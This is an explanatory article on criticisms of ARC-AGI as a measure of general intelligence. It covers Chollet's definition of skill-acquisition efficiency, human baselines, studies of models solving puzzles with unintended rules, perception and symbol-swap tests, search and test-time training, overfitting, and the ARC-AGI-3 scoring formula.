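# Criticisms of ARC-AGI as a measure of general intelligence, and the replies

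## What does ARC-AGI test, and what was claimed for it?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and runs yearly competitions. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of an unstated rule and must apply the rule to a new case. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, separately from how much it already knows. Many people now read the scores as a sign of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Critics doubt that the scores support that reading, and most of their objections concern the inference from puzzle scores to intelligence.

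### One task, from demonstrations to answer

A single puzzle, or task, consists of a few pairs of grids and one further grid. Each pair shows an input and the output that the hidden rule makes of it. The solver must work out the rule and produce the output for the last grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very small task, on grids of two cells by two, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

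| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Every demonstration starts with one coloured cell and ends with the whole grid in that colour, so the answer to the test is a grid of four 8s. This is easy, but it requires a little generalisation, because the demonstrations include neither the colour 8 nor a coloured cell at bottom right. A narrower rule, "fill the grid with the colour found in the left-hand column", also fits all three demonstrations but fails the test, where the left-hand column is blank. People pass over that rule because it seems an odd thing for a puzzle-maker to mean, and a machine needs some similar preference among rules to get the answer right.

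Real tasks are bigger, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) allowed grids from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten colours, with an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task. The solver has to choose the height and width of the output as well as the colour of each cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally gave solvers three attempts at each test grid and told them after each only whether it was right. ARC Prize (2025) allows two attempts. The score on the grid puzzles is the share of tasks solved.

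Chollet published 800 of his 1,000 original tasks and withheld the other 200, so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. The Foundation now withholds two sets of tasks. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and the private set for offline competition runs.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The secrecy follows from a definition of intelligence that Chollet set out in the same paper. Someone who plays chess well is probably intelligent in other ways too, because people aren't born knowing chess and must use some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program because its developers can write in knowledge of the game or supply unlimited practice, and in Chollet's phrase they "buy" the skill. He concluded that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead,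 or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He meant this as a definition researchers could use, not as the only correct one.

In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over possible courses of training. Skill is how well the system finally performs the task. Chollet defined the other quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Here the object is the shortest program that solves the task to a chosen standard.

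- Priors are the share of that solution which the system already holds before training begins.
- Experience is the share that training makes available to it. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts, so repeating a lesson it has absorbed adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples also works on the test.

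An invented example shows how this differs from a test score. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. System A starts with 40 of those bits, gets 30 from the demonstrations, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. If it solves the task, with skill counted as 1, the task contributes 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43. System B's developers trained it on thousands of similar puzzles, so it starts with 90 bits, gets 5 more, and faces a difficulty of 0.05. If it also solves the task, the task contributes 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. By the formula, A has shown roughly eight times as much intelligence on this task as B. On ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, each would get credit for one solved task.

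An ARC score measures skill but not the other quantities in Chollet's definition of intelligence. Those can't be calculated exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and Chollet himself wrote of using an approximation. He tried to hold them constant by using tasks that are new to everyone, giving few demonstrations, and choosing tasks for which he thought it would be hard to generate more training data artificially. If this works, the system that solves more tasks is also the more efficient learner, so the percentage solved is enough to rank two systems. But if developers can add relevant knowledge or practice without disclosing it, the less efficient learner may score higher.

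### Core knowledge priors and the fairness argument

That leaves built-in knowledge, which no test can reduce to nothing. Chollet's solution was to fix it at what people are born with. He drew on core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke, according to which infants come equipped with a few basic systems for making sense of the world. Chollet listed four:

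- objects, which hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other by contact;
- agents, which pursue goals;
- small numbers, with counting, comparison and simple arithmetic;
- elementary geometry, including symmetry, distance, and inside and outside.

An object in the grids may be a patch of touching cells of one colour, and quantities stay below about ten. The grids contain no language, arrows or pictures of real things. Chollet thought the idea of agents was useful for some tasks but perhaps not strictly necessary for any.

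Chollet argues that a fair comparison between a person and a machine has to account for what each knew at the start, because extra prior knowledge can stand in for intelligence. Measuring all of that knowledge is impractical, so he proposes comparing only systems with similar priors and stating those priors in full. People cannot set aside their innate knowledge, so it has to be the common starting point, and the puzzles must avoid anything that only one side could have learned. A difference in results then reflects how well each side used the same information.

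Chollet set the condition that developers should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Read strictly, this would rule out the current practice of testing large language models, since they have all absorbed an enormous amount of text. His own formula suggests a more lenient reading, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Knowing the kings of France, for example, doesn't help a model solve a grid puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defends the design in similar terms, arguing that puzzles without cultural content put people and machines on a comparable footing. The lenient reading seems more sensible, but it makes fairness depend on how much a model already knows about puzzles of this kind.

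In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 volunteers and found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. This is decent evidence that specialist training does not help with the tasks, but weaker evidence that they need only innate knowledge, because people also bring acquired knowledge, and anything all the volunteers had learned would not show up as a difference between them.

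### What each version added, and what "100% solvable" means

The first two versions share the format described above. Chollet and colleagues made the second harder by combining rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes, and fit each into the matching hole. In another, each object's position depends on the previous one's, so the solver must work them out in order. They also wanted the second version to distinguish better between high scorers, since able people could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort.

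The third version consists of turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours and has a handful of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each of the 135 games, or environments, has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with human players.

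| Version | What it added | How its makers established that people can solve it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Static grid puzzles, each with its own rule | At least one of three high-IQ people solved each task | Chollet |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Several interacting rules, chains of dependent steps, rules that vary with context, symbols defined within the task | 407 people took part; at least two solved every task kept | Chollet and colleagues |
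| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Interaction, exploration, goals that the player must discover | 486 people took part, about ten per environment; at least two finished every environment kept | *ARC-AGI-3* |

The human baseline became much more reliable over time. For ARC-AGI-1, the Foundation's own data on the private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. But the claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks is easy to misread. ARC Prize (2026) announced the third version with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people in a panel of about ten finished each environment. The Foundation revised or dropped environments that didn't meet this standard, so the human figure was bound to be 100%.

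Individuals do much less well. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public environments, and 145 of them (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten people who played one environment finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played another did. The Foundation designed the public environments to be easier than the withheld ones. On ARC-AGI-2, people solved the average task in 75% of attempts, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the average individual's score at 60%. For ARC-AGI-1, the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers who averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each task, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded.

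Some of the shortfall is probably due to limited effort. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well under the soft limit of 20. Even so, the panel figure supports only the claim that people can solve the puzzles. A machine that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would have beaten the average volunteer but still been 30 points below the advertised human level of 100%.

### The 2019 claim and Chollet's own doubts

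Chollet thought that a machine able to solve ARC at a human level could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. His first reason was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success across cognitive tasks, though whether this also holds for machines is the question at issue. His second was that a solver built on human priors should have a scope close to the human one. Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hopes that Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, had for computer chess in 1973. But ARC Prize later described ARC-AGI-1 as an "AGI yardstick".

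Chollet also listed the weaknesses of his test, and later critics have raised many of the same ones. He had no measure of how much generalisation the tasks required, either individually or as a set, and hoped to estimate it from how many people failed each task. He and his colleagues later used human success rates to balance the sets of ARC-AGI-2. These rates show how hard the tasks are for people, but they do not provide a value for the generalisation term in the formula.

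No one had tested the validity of the scores either, that is, whether they predict performance at anything else. Chollet proposed large studies of human test-takers, then studies of AI solvers once these existed. Until someone does that work, inferring usefulness elsewhere from puzzle scores relies on an analogy with human intelligence tests.

He worried too that 1,000 tasks might overlap in their underlying ideas, which would let a program succeed by a shortcut that required no intelligence. He planned public competitions partly to find such shortcuts, and expected any that existed to be found quickly. He was also unsure that his puzzles captured the priors people are born with, since psychologists have not settled what those are. He found the all-or-nothing marking too crude, and suggested scoring solvers by how much feedback they needed and letting them ask for new examples. ARC-AGI-3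 partly adopts this idea by counting actions.

Leading systems now score near the top of all three versions of ARC-AGI. Vahdati and colleagues report 96% on ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the best run. The dispute has therefore moved from whether machines can pass the tests to what passing shows.

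## Do models grasp the idea behind a puzzle, or exploit how the grid is written?

A solver can produce the right grid for a reason the puzzle-maker didn't intend. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction and analogy at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her main criticism of ARC on this possibility. She likes the puzzles as a challenge for AI, but doubts that the share a system gets right shows whether it has understood the ideas in them.

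### Using a concept in varied contexts

Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. Someone who grasps "barrier" can apply it to a fence, a high price or an entrance exam. We expect a person who solves one puzzle about what is on top to solve others, and they thought people too readily expect the same of machines. They tested the program that had come second in a 2020 ARC competition. It had solved one ARC task about the topmost stripe and another about moving objects to a boundary. On new tasks built around the same ideas, it solved 4 of 14 about top and bottom and 1 of 12 about boundaries. The test sets were small, and they offered the results only as an illustration.

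The full-sized version is ConceptARC. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote ten tasks for each. Each task has three test grids, giving 30 test items per concept and 480 in all (later papers often count each item as a task). They kept the tasks easy for people and varied how each concept appeared, reasoning that a shortcut might solve one variation but would be very unlikely to solve most of the tasks for a concept.

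The 2023 scores are now out of date. With three guesses per item, people averaged about 91% across the concepts, compared with 51% for the winning program from the 2020 competition, 28% for the runner-up, and 19% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The winning program searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. When people got an item wrong, they had often clearly understood the idea but made a mistake in applying it, while the machines' errors were harder to interpret.

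The question became more pressing when OpenAI's o3 model set an ARC-AGI-1 record in December 2024. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, asked whether o3 was using the kind of abstraction the test was meant to measure. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, it played far worse, apparently because it had learned to match pixel patterns to moves, without any general notion of a paddle or a ball. She wanted ARC solvers tested on variations of a task, variations of a concept, and the same concepts outside ARC, and on how well they could explain their answers.

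### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group took up the last of these suggestions. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between performance, the score a system gets, and competence, the general ability that testers hope the score reflects. Mitchell lists the revised 2026 version among papers to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

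The researchers gave ConceptARC to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for an answer grid and a rule in words. They compared these rules with ones that people wrote during the 2023 study. They classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the idea the task was built on, unintended if it fit all the demonstrations through some other pattern, or wrong if it didn't fit the demonstrations.

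In one task, each input shows several coloured objects and the output omits the top and bottom ones. One person wrote: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was much the same, and the researchers classed both as intended. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by number of cells, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and deleted the first two. This happens to fit every demonstration, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, so the researchers classed the rule as unintended. It gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule deleted all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit every demonstration.

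Ordinary scoring would catch Gemini's mistake there, but it misses a wrong rule when the answer is correct. In another task, the correct rule is to find the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour numbers and take the second smallest, but its answer was correct.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
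|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, text, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text, with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored higher than people, 77.1% against 73%. All the scores are for a single guess, which is why the human figure is lower than in 2023. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule when it could write and run Python code, and about 32% when it could not, compared with about 7% for people. The models' rules also tended to mention cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects and shapes.

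The study's figures suggest that unintended rules generalise less well than intended ones, even to the next grid of the same task. With Python, o3 produced a correct grid about 96% of the time when its rule was intended, but only about 55% of the time when it was unintended. Ordinary scoring therefore already penalises nearly half of the unintended rules.

The comparison with people is less certain. Nearly a fifth of people's correct answers had a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify, and the 2023 study collected no rules for wrong answers. o3 with Python gave both a correct grid and a clearly intended rule on 55% of items, and people did so on 54%. If the unclassified human rules resembled the rest, the figure for people would be about 66%. Among people's correct answers whose rules could be classified, about 9% had an unintended or wrong rule, a third of o3's share. People probably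 relied on the intended ideas more often than o3 did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Other weaknesses seem less serious. A model's written rule may not show how it reached its answer, but rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Sorting the rules took judgement, and four annotators working separately on 192 of them agreed about 85% of the time. Individual examples call for some caution. When the team ran 48 items three times, each model's rule kept the same label in all three runs for only a little over half of the items, though the overall rates were stable. The team tried only low and medium reasoning effort, and models might discard more of their odd rules at higher effort.

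A larger problem is that people never saw the text version. Someone given only rows of digits might also look for patterns in the digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score on text to humanlike abstraction. That is a fair defence of their main claim, but the comparison of 27% with 7% still mixes a difference between solvers with a difference in what they were shown.

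Neither Chollet nor the ARC Prize Foundation appears to have replied directly to the study. Chollet's definition of intelligence partly answers it, since the definition does not require the learner to think as people do. But his hopes for a successful solver rested partly on its using human priors, which a rule that sorts shapes by colour code does not use. None of the three versions of ARC-AGI asks the solver to state its rule, so their scores can't show whether a model grasped the idea behind a puzzle.

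### Numbers for machines, pictures for people

Models usually receive an ARC grid as text, one row of digits after another, so a cell and the cell directly below it may be dozens of symbols apart. People see the whole grid at once, in colour. A model might therefore fail because it can't identify the objects, even if it could have worked out the rule.

When Beger and colleagues gave the models images instead of text, o3's score at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. With Python, which let it use computer-vision software on the image, o3 scored 29.2%, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. Gemini found the intended rule for 23.5% of items and produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the dimensions of the grid, which is enough to make an answer wrong, so the scores understated how often they had found the idea. Images also made the models worse at finding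 the rules. With text and Python, about 57% of o3's rules were the intended ones.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar compared success rates with grid size. Size made little difference to people. Language models before o3, which read the grids as text, did well on the smallest tasks but struggled once the demonstrations contained more than about 512 cells, while o3 coped with perhaps 4,096. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have around 1,024, so a model that gets somewhat better at handling long grids can solve many more of them. Bober-Irizar suggested that o3's jump in score therefore overstated its advance in reasoning.

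Larger tasks might also need more reasoning, so he tested the effect of size directly by duplicating every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved at the first try. The idea behind each puzzle stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that loss is luck, because o1-mini doesn't solve the same tasks every time. On the unaltered puzzles, it had repeated 39 of 57 earlier successes, a loss of about a third, compared with about four-fifths on the enlarged ones. In earlier work, he and a colleague had found that letting older models read grids by column as well as by row could as much as double their scores.

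Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning completely. They had a model describe each image in words, one at a time so that it couldn't compare them, and then had a model solve the puzzle with the descriptions available. Scores rose substantially. They also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to misperceived images. They used three related sets of puzzles rather than ARC-AGI itself, and their models worked from images, so the 80% figure can't be applied to the usual scores from text input.

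It is debatable whether this is a fault in the test or in the models. Bober-Irizar raised the question himself, and thought it reasonable to expect a truly general intelligence to cope with bigger grids. According to Mitchell, Chollet regarded ARC as a domain of abstract two-dimensional patterns, not a visual one. On that view, the digits contain everything a solver needs. But people come to the grids with a highly evolved visual system, which Chollet's list of shared priors leaves out. A low score on its own is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning, though a high score is more informative because the model has solved the puzzles in an awkward format that people did not have to use.

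### Swapping the symbols

If the digits are only labels for colours, other labels should work equally well. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or similar symbol (0 became an exclamation mark, for example) and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They ran the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 twice with digits and twice with symbols.

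| Tasks | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The score fell every time, so part of it depended on a feature that ought to be irrelevant. The researchers concluded that training on ARC tasks had overfitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits. That may well be right, and the Foundation has also reported signs of overfitting, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. GPT-5.2 has presumably seen far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation, and may read them better even if it never trained on an ARC puzzle. Shuffling the digits among the colours would help to separate these explanations, as would swapping symbols on puzzles too new for any model to have seen.

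*INDUCTION* (2026), a study of logic problems, consistently replaced the names of objects and properties with nonsense words in 30 problems. GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 20 to 22, while those of Google's Gemini 3 fell from 12 to 10. This is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-5.2 has trouble with unfamiliar labels in general, but the sample is very small, and a nonsense word in a logic problem is not much like a question mark in a grid.

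GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score with unusual symbols in place of digits, so memorised digit patterns can't account for most of that performance. On ARC-AGI-2 it kept three-quarters of its score in one run and less than three-fifths in the other. Dependence on how the grid is written may therefore be greater on harder tasks, but two runs of one model are too few to be sure.

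### Follow-ups on 2026 models

No one appears to have repeated the rule classification or the image test on models released in 2026. The nearest thing comes from the same group. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked models to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
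- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work back from an output to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the tasks in the ordinary way, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 73% and Kimi K2.5 solved 63%. The models passed all five exercises on between 21% (MiniMax) and 58% (Gemini) of the tasks, 25 to 52 points below their ordinary scores. On 50 new tasks, no model passed all five more than 8% of the time.

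Much of the drop in these scores seems to come from plain unreliability. A solver that passed each exercise 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To see whether variety itself exposed failures, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different exercises, and in 20.2% with the same exercise repeated five times. Without the exercise of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. The researchers didn't test people on the five exercises, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall.

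Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another exercise was wrong, the two matched only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed here, because a correct program and a wrong answer will usually differ. The result still shows that the model could express the right rule in one setting and fail to follow it in another, which is a different failing from the shortcuts of 2025.

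*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for open-weight models on a larger set of 1,600 newly generated tasks, which cover the 16 ConceptARC concepts and have ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. A single test grid per task would have hidden much of this inconsistency. The inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that the model had the wrong rule, since a solver that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten only 35% of the time. The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. The original tasks have been public since 2023 and may have been in the models' training data, but the new tasks may also be harder.

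Mondorf and colleagues then recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after the last demonstration and measured which tasks it represented similarly. At the layer with the strongest effect, two tasks that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were represented more similarly than two that needed different ones in 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. The figure fell to just under 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. Grouping tasks by ConceptARC concept gave a weaker result, 64.5%. This is evidence that models pick up more than the surface of each grid, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to produce its answers.

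## How much of a score comes from search, practice and surrounding software?

A system can find the right grid by trying millions of rules until one fits, or by training on a vast number of similar puzzles. The software around a language model also affects its score, by controlling what information carries over from one move to the next. Critics argue that all three can raise a score without making the system better at learning something new.

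### Trying combinations of grid operations

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by what *ARC-AGI-3* calls "brute-force program search". The method is simple:

1. A person writes a library of small grid operations, such as "rotate by 90 degrees" or "crop to the largest object".
2. The program applies each operation to the input of every demonstration and compares the results with the outputs.
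3. If no single operation works, it tries chains of two, then three, and so on.
4. When a chain reproduces every output, the program applies it to the test grid and submits the result.

The winner's 142 operations can form 20,164 chains of two, about 2.9 million chains of three and about 407 million chains of four. Search therefore does well on puzzles with short solutions but soon runs out of time on those with longer ones. Much of the insight comes from the person who supplied the operations.

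The winner's 20% understates the problem, because different entries solved different tasks. According to the Foundation's technical report on the 2024 competition, 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one of the 2020 entries, using methods that few people would call intelligent.

Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such search, and it mostly does. Puzzles that combine several rules need longer chains, though cleverer search still solves some of them. Case and Danger's 2026 paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describes a program with no neural network that evolves candidate rules and uses built-in notions of core knowledge to decide what to try. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. That score would have been roughly enough for third place in the 2025 competition, although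 competition entries faced private tasks and Case and Danger could study the public ones. Leading systems now score far higher.

### Many attempts by a language model

Language models can also search by attempting the same puzzle many times. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the higher score took 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

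The system made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle but could submit only two answers, so it had to choose among its attempts without knowing which were right. Still, the extra computing raised the score only from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 1.6 points for each doubling, and no person works through a puzzle a thousand times. The objection counts against the higher score much more than the lower one, which was already a record.

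Outside developers have since added search on top of finished models. ARC Prize (2025) describes "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations and uses the errors to improve it. The startup Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, raising its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq later reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for under $8 per task.

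The Foundation responds to heavy search by publishing its cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. The competitions also limit computing costs to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to the same page.

Publishing costs lets readers see when a score was expensive, and results under the competition limit show that a high score no longer has to be. According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline. That is higher than o3-preview's best score, which was on easier puzzles. But cost per task covers only the test itself, so a system can be cheap to run even if its developer spent heavily on training it.

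### Practice before and during the test

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won in 2025 with a score of 24.03% at about 20 cents per task. Its model was small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). ARC Prize attributes the result to synthetic puzzles, test-time training and data augmentation.

Data augmentation turns one puzzle into many. A developer can make another valid puzzle by rotating every grid in the original the same way or swapping its colours consistently. There are eight ways to rotate or mirror a grid and 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colours, so a single puzzle can have up to 2.9 million variants. With synthetic puzzles, developers generate new rules as well as new versions of old ones.

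In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights after it has seen the puzzle it must solve. Given three demonstrations, it might treat two as examples and the third as a question, compare its answer with the known output, and update its weights to reduce the error. It repeats this with each demonstration held back in turn, and with augmented copies, before it attempts the test grid. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this method the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

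Synthetic puzzles are the most suspect of these kinds of practice, because they can supply rules that the system would otherwise have had to work out for itself. A system that trains harder on the demonstrations is using only what every solver gets. Augmentation adds little more than the knowledge that rotations and colours usually don't matter, which people also have.

Some small systems do surprisingly well without practice on other puzzles. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. With 76,000 parameters, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. By Chollet's standard, this is more impressive than the same score from a heavily trained model, though CompressARC's designers built some useful knowledge into the network's structure.

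Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a result less favorable to the test. He trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. He says the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation ones. If so, a system can prepare for the ideas in the test without having seen the tasks, which is the kind of overlap Chollet worried about in 2019.

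### What the Foundation conceded

In late 2025 ARC Prize acknowledged that keeping test puzzles hidden was no longer enough to rule out overfitting. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test exposes the problem. Here, the model has trained on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer very new to it, and it passes.

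*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could bring this about. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. The developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles. Chollet had assumed that extra training data would be hard to generate, so one reason for treating the score as a measure of learning efficiency no longer holds. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both grid versions, but says it can't tell whether developers intended it.

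A published line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reads: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model used the standard ARC colour code. The pairing of 3 with green is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it somewhere.

This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but weak evidence about how much the material helped. The colour code has been public since 2019, and a model could learn it from web pages or plotting software without training on any generated puzzles. ARC Prize also says it is not sure how much this overfitting helps. The symbol-swap results are consistent with the same suspicion, but they don't show how much the material helped either.

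*ARC-AGI-3* asserts that "No prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help in solving ARC-AGI-1", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of overfitting a page or two later. Chollet's argument requires both that systems can't memorise answers and that they have had equal practice. Hidden test sets seem to have prevented memorisation, but they haven't kept practice equal.

The same doubt applies to Chen's 91.25%. Faisal credits the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but a rise from 24% to 91% in a year could reflect better learning, more practice or both. Because the winning solutions are open source, researchers can find out how much practice went into them, which they can't do for most commercial models.

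For the third version, the Foundation changed the hidden set. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 withheld ones. The designers deliberately made the withheld games different from the public ones. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

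Search remained a worry with games, since a program can press buttons until something happens. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition used a more informed version of roughly this approach, and the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games. For the final version, the designers set a limit that a player choosing actions at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allowed easier opening levels, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving one such level.

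The main defence is the scoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32 for a level, but the accompanying text also gives the limit as 1.15.)

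Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a six-level game is 20 actions, and a model takes 25. Its efficiency is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8, which is squared to give a level score of 0.64. The fourth level has a weight of 4 out of a total of 21, so it adds 0.64 × 4/21, or 12.2 percentage points, to the game score. Matching the baseline would have added 19.0 points, and taking 40 actions would have added 4.8. In its own tests, the Foundation cuts off a model that uses more than five times the baseline.

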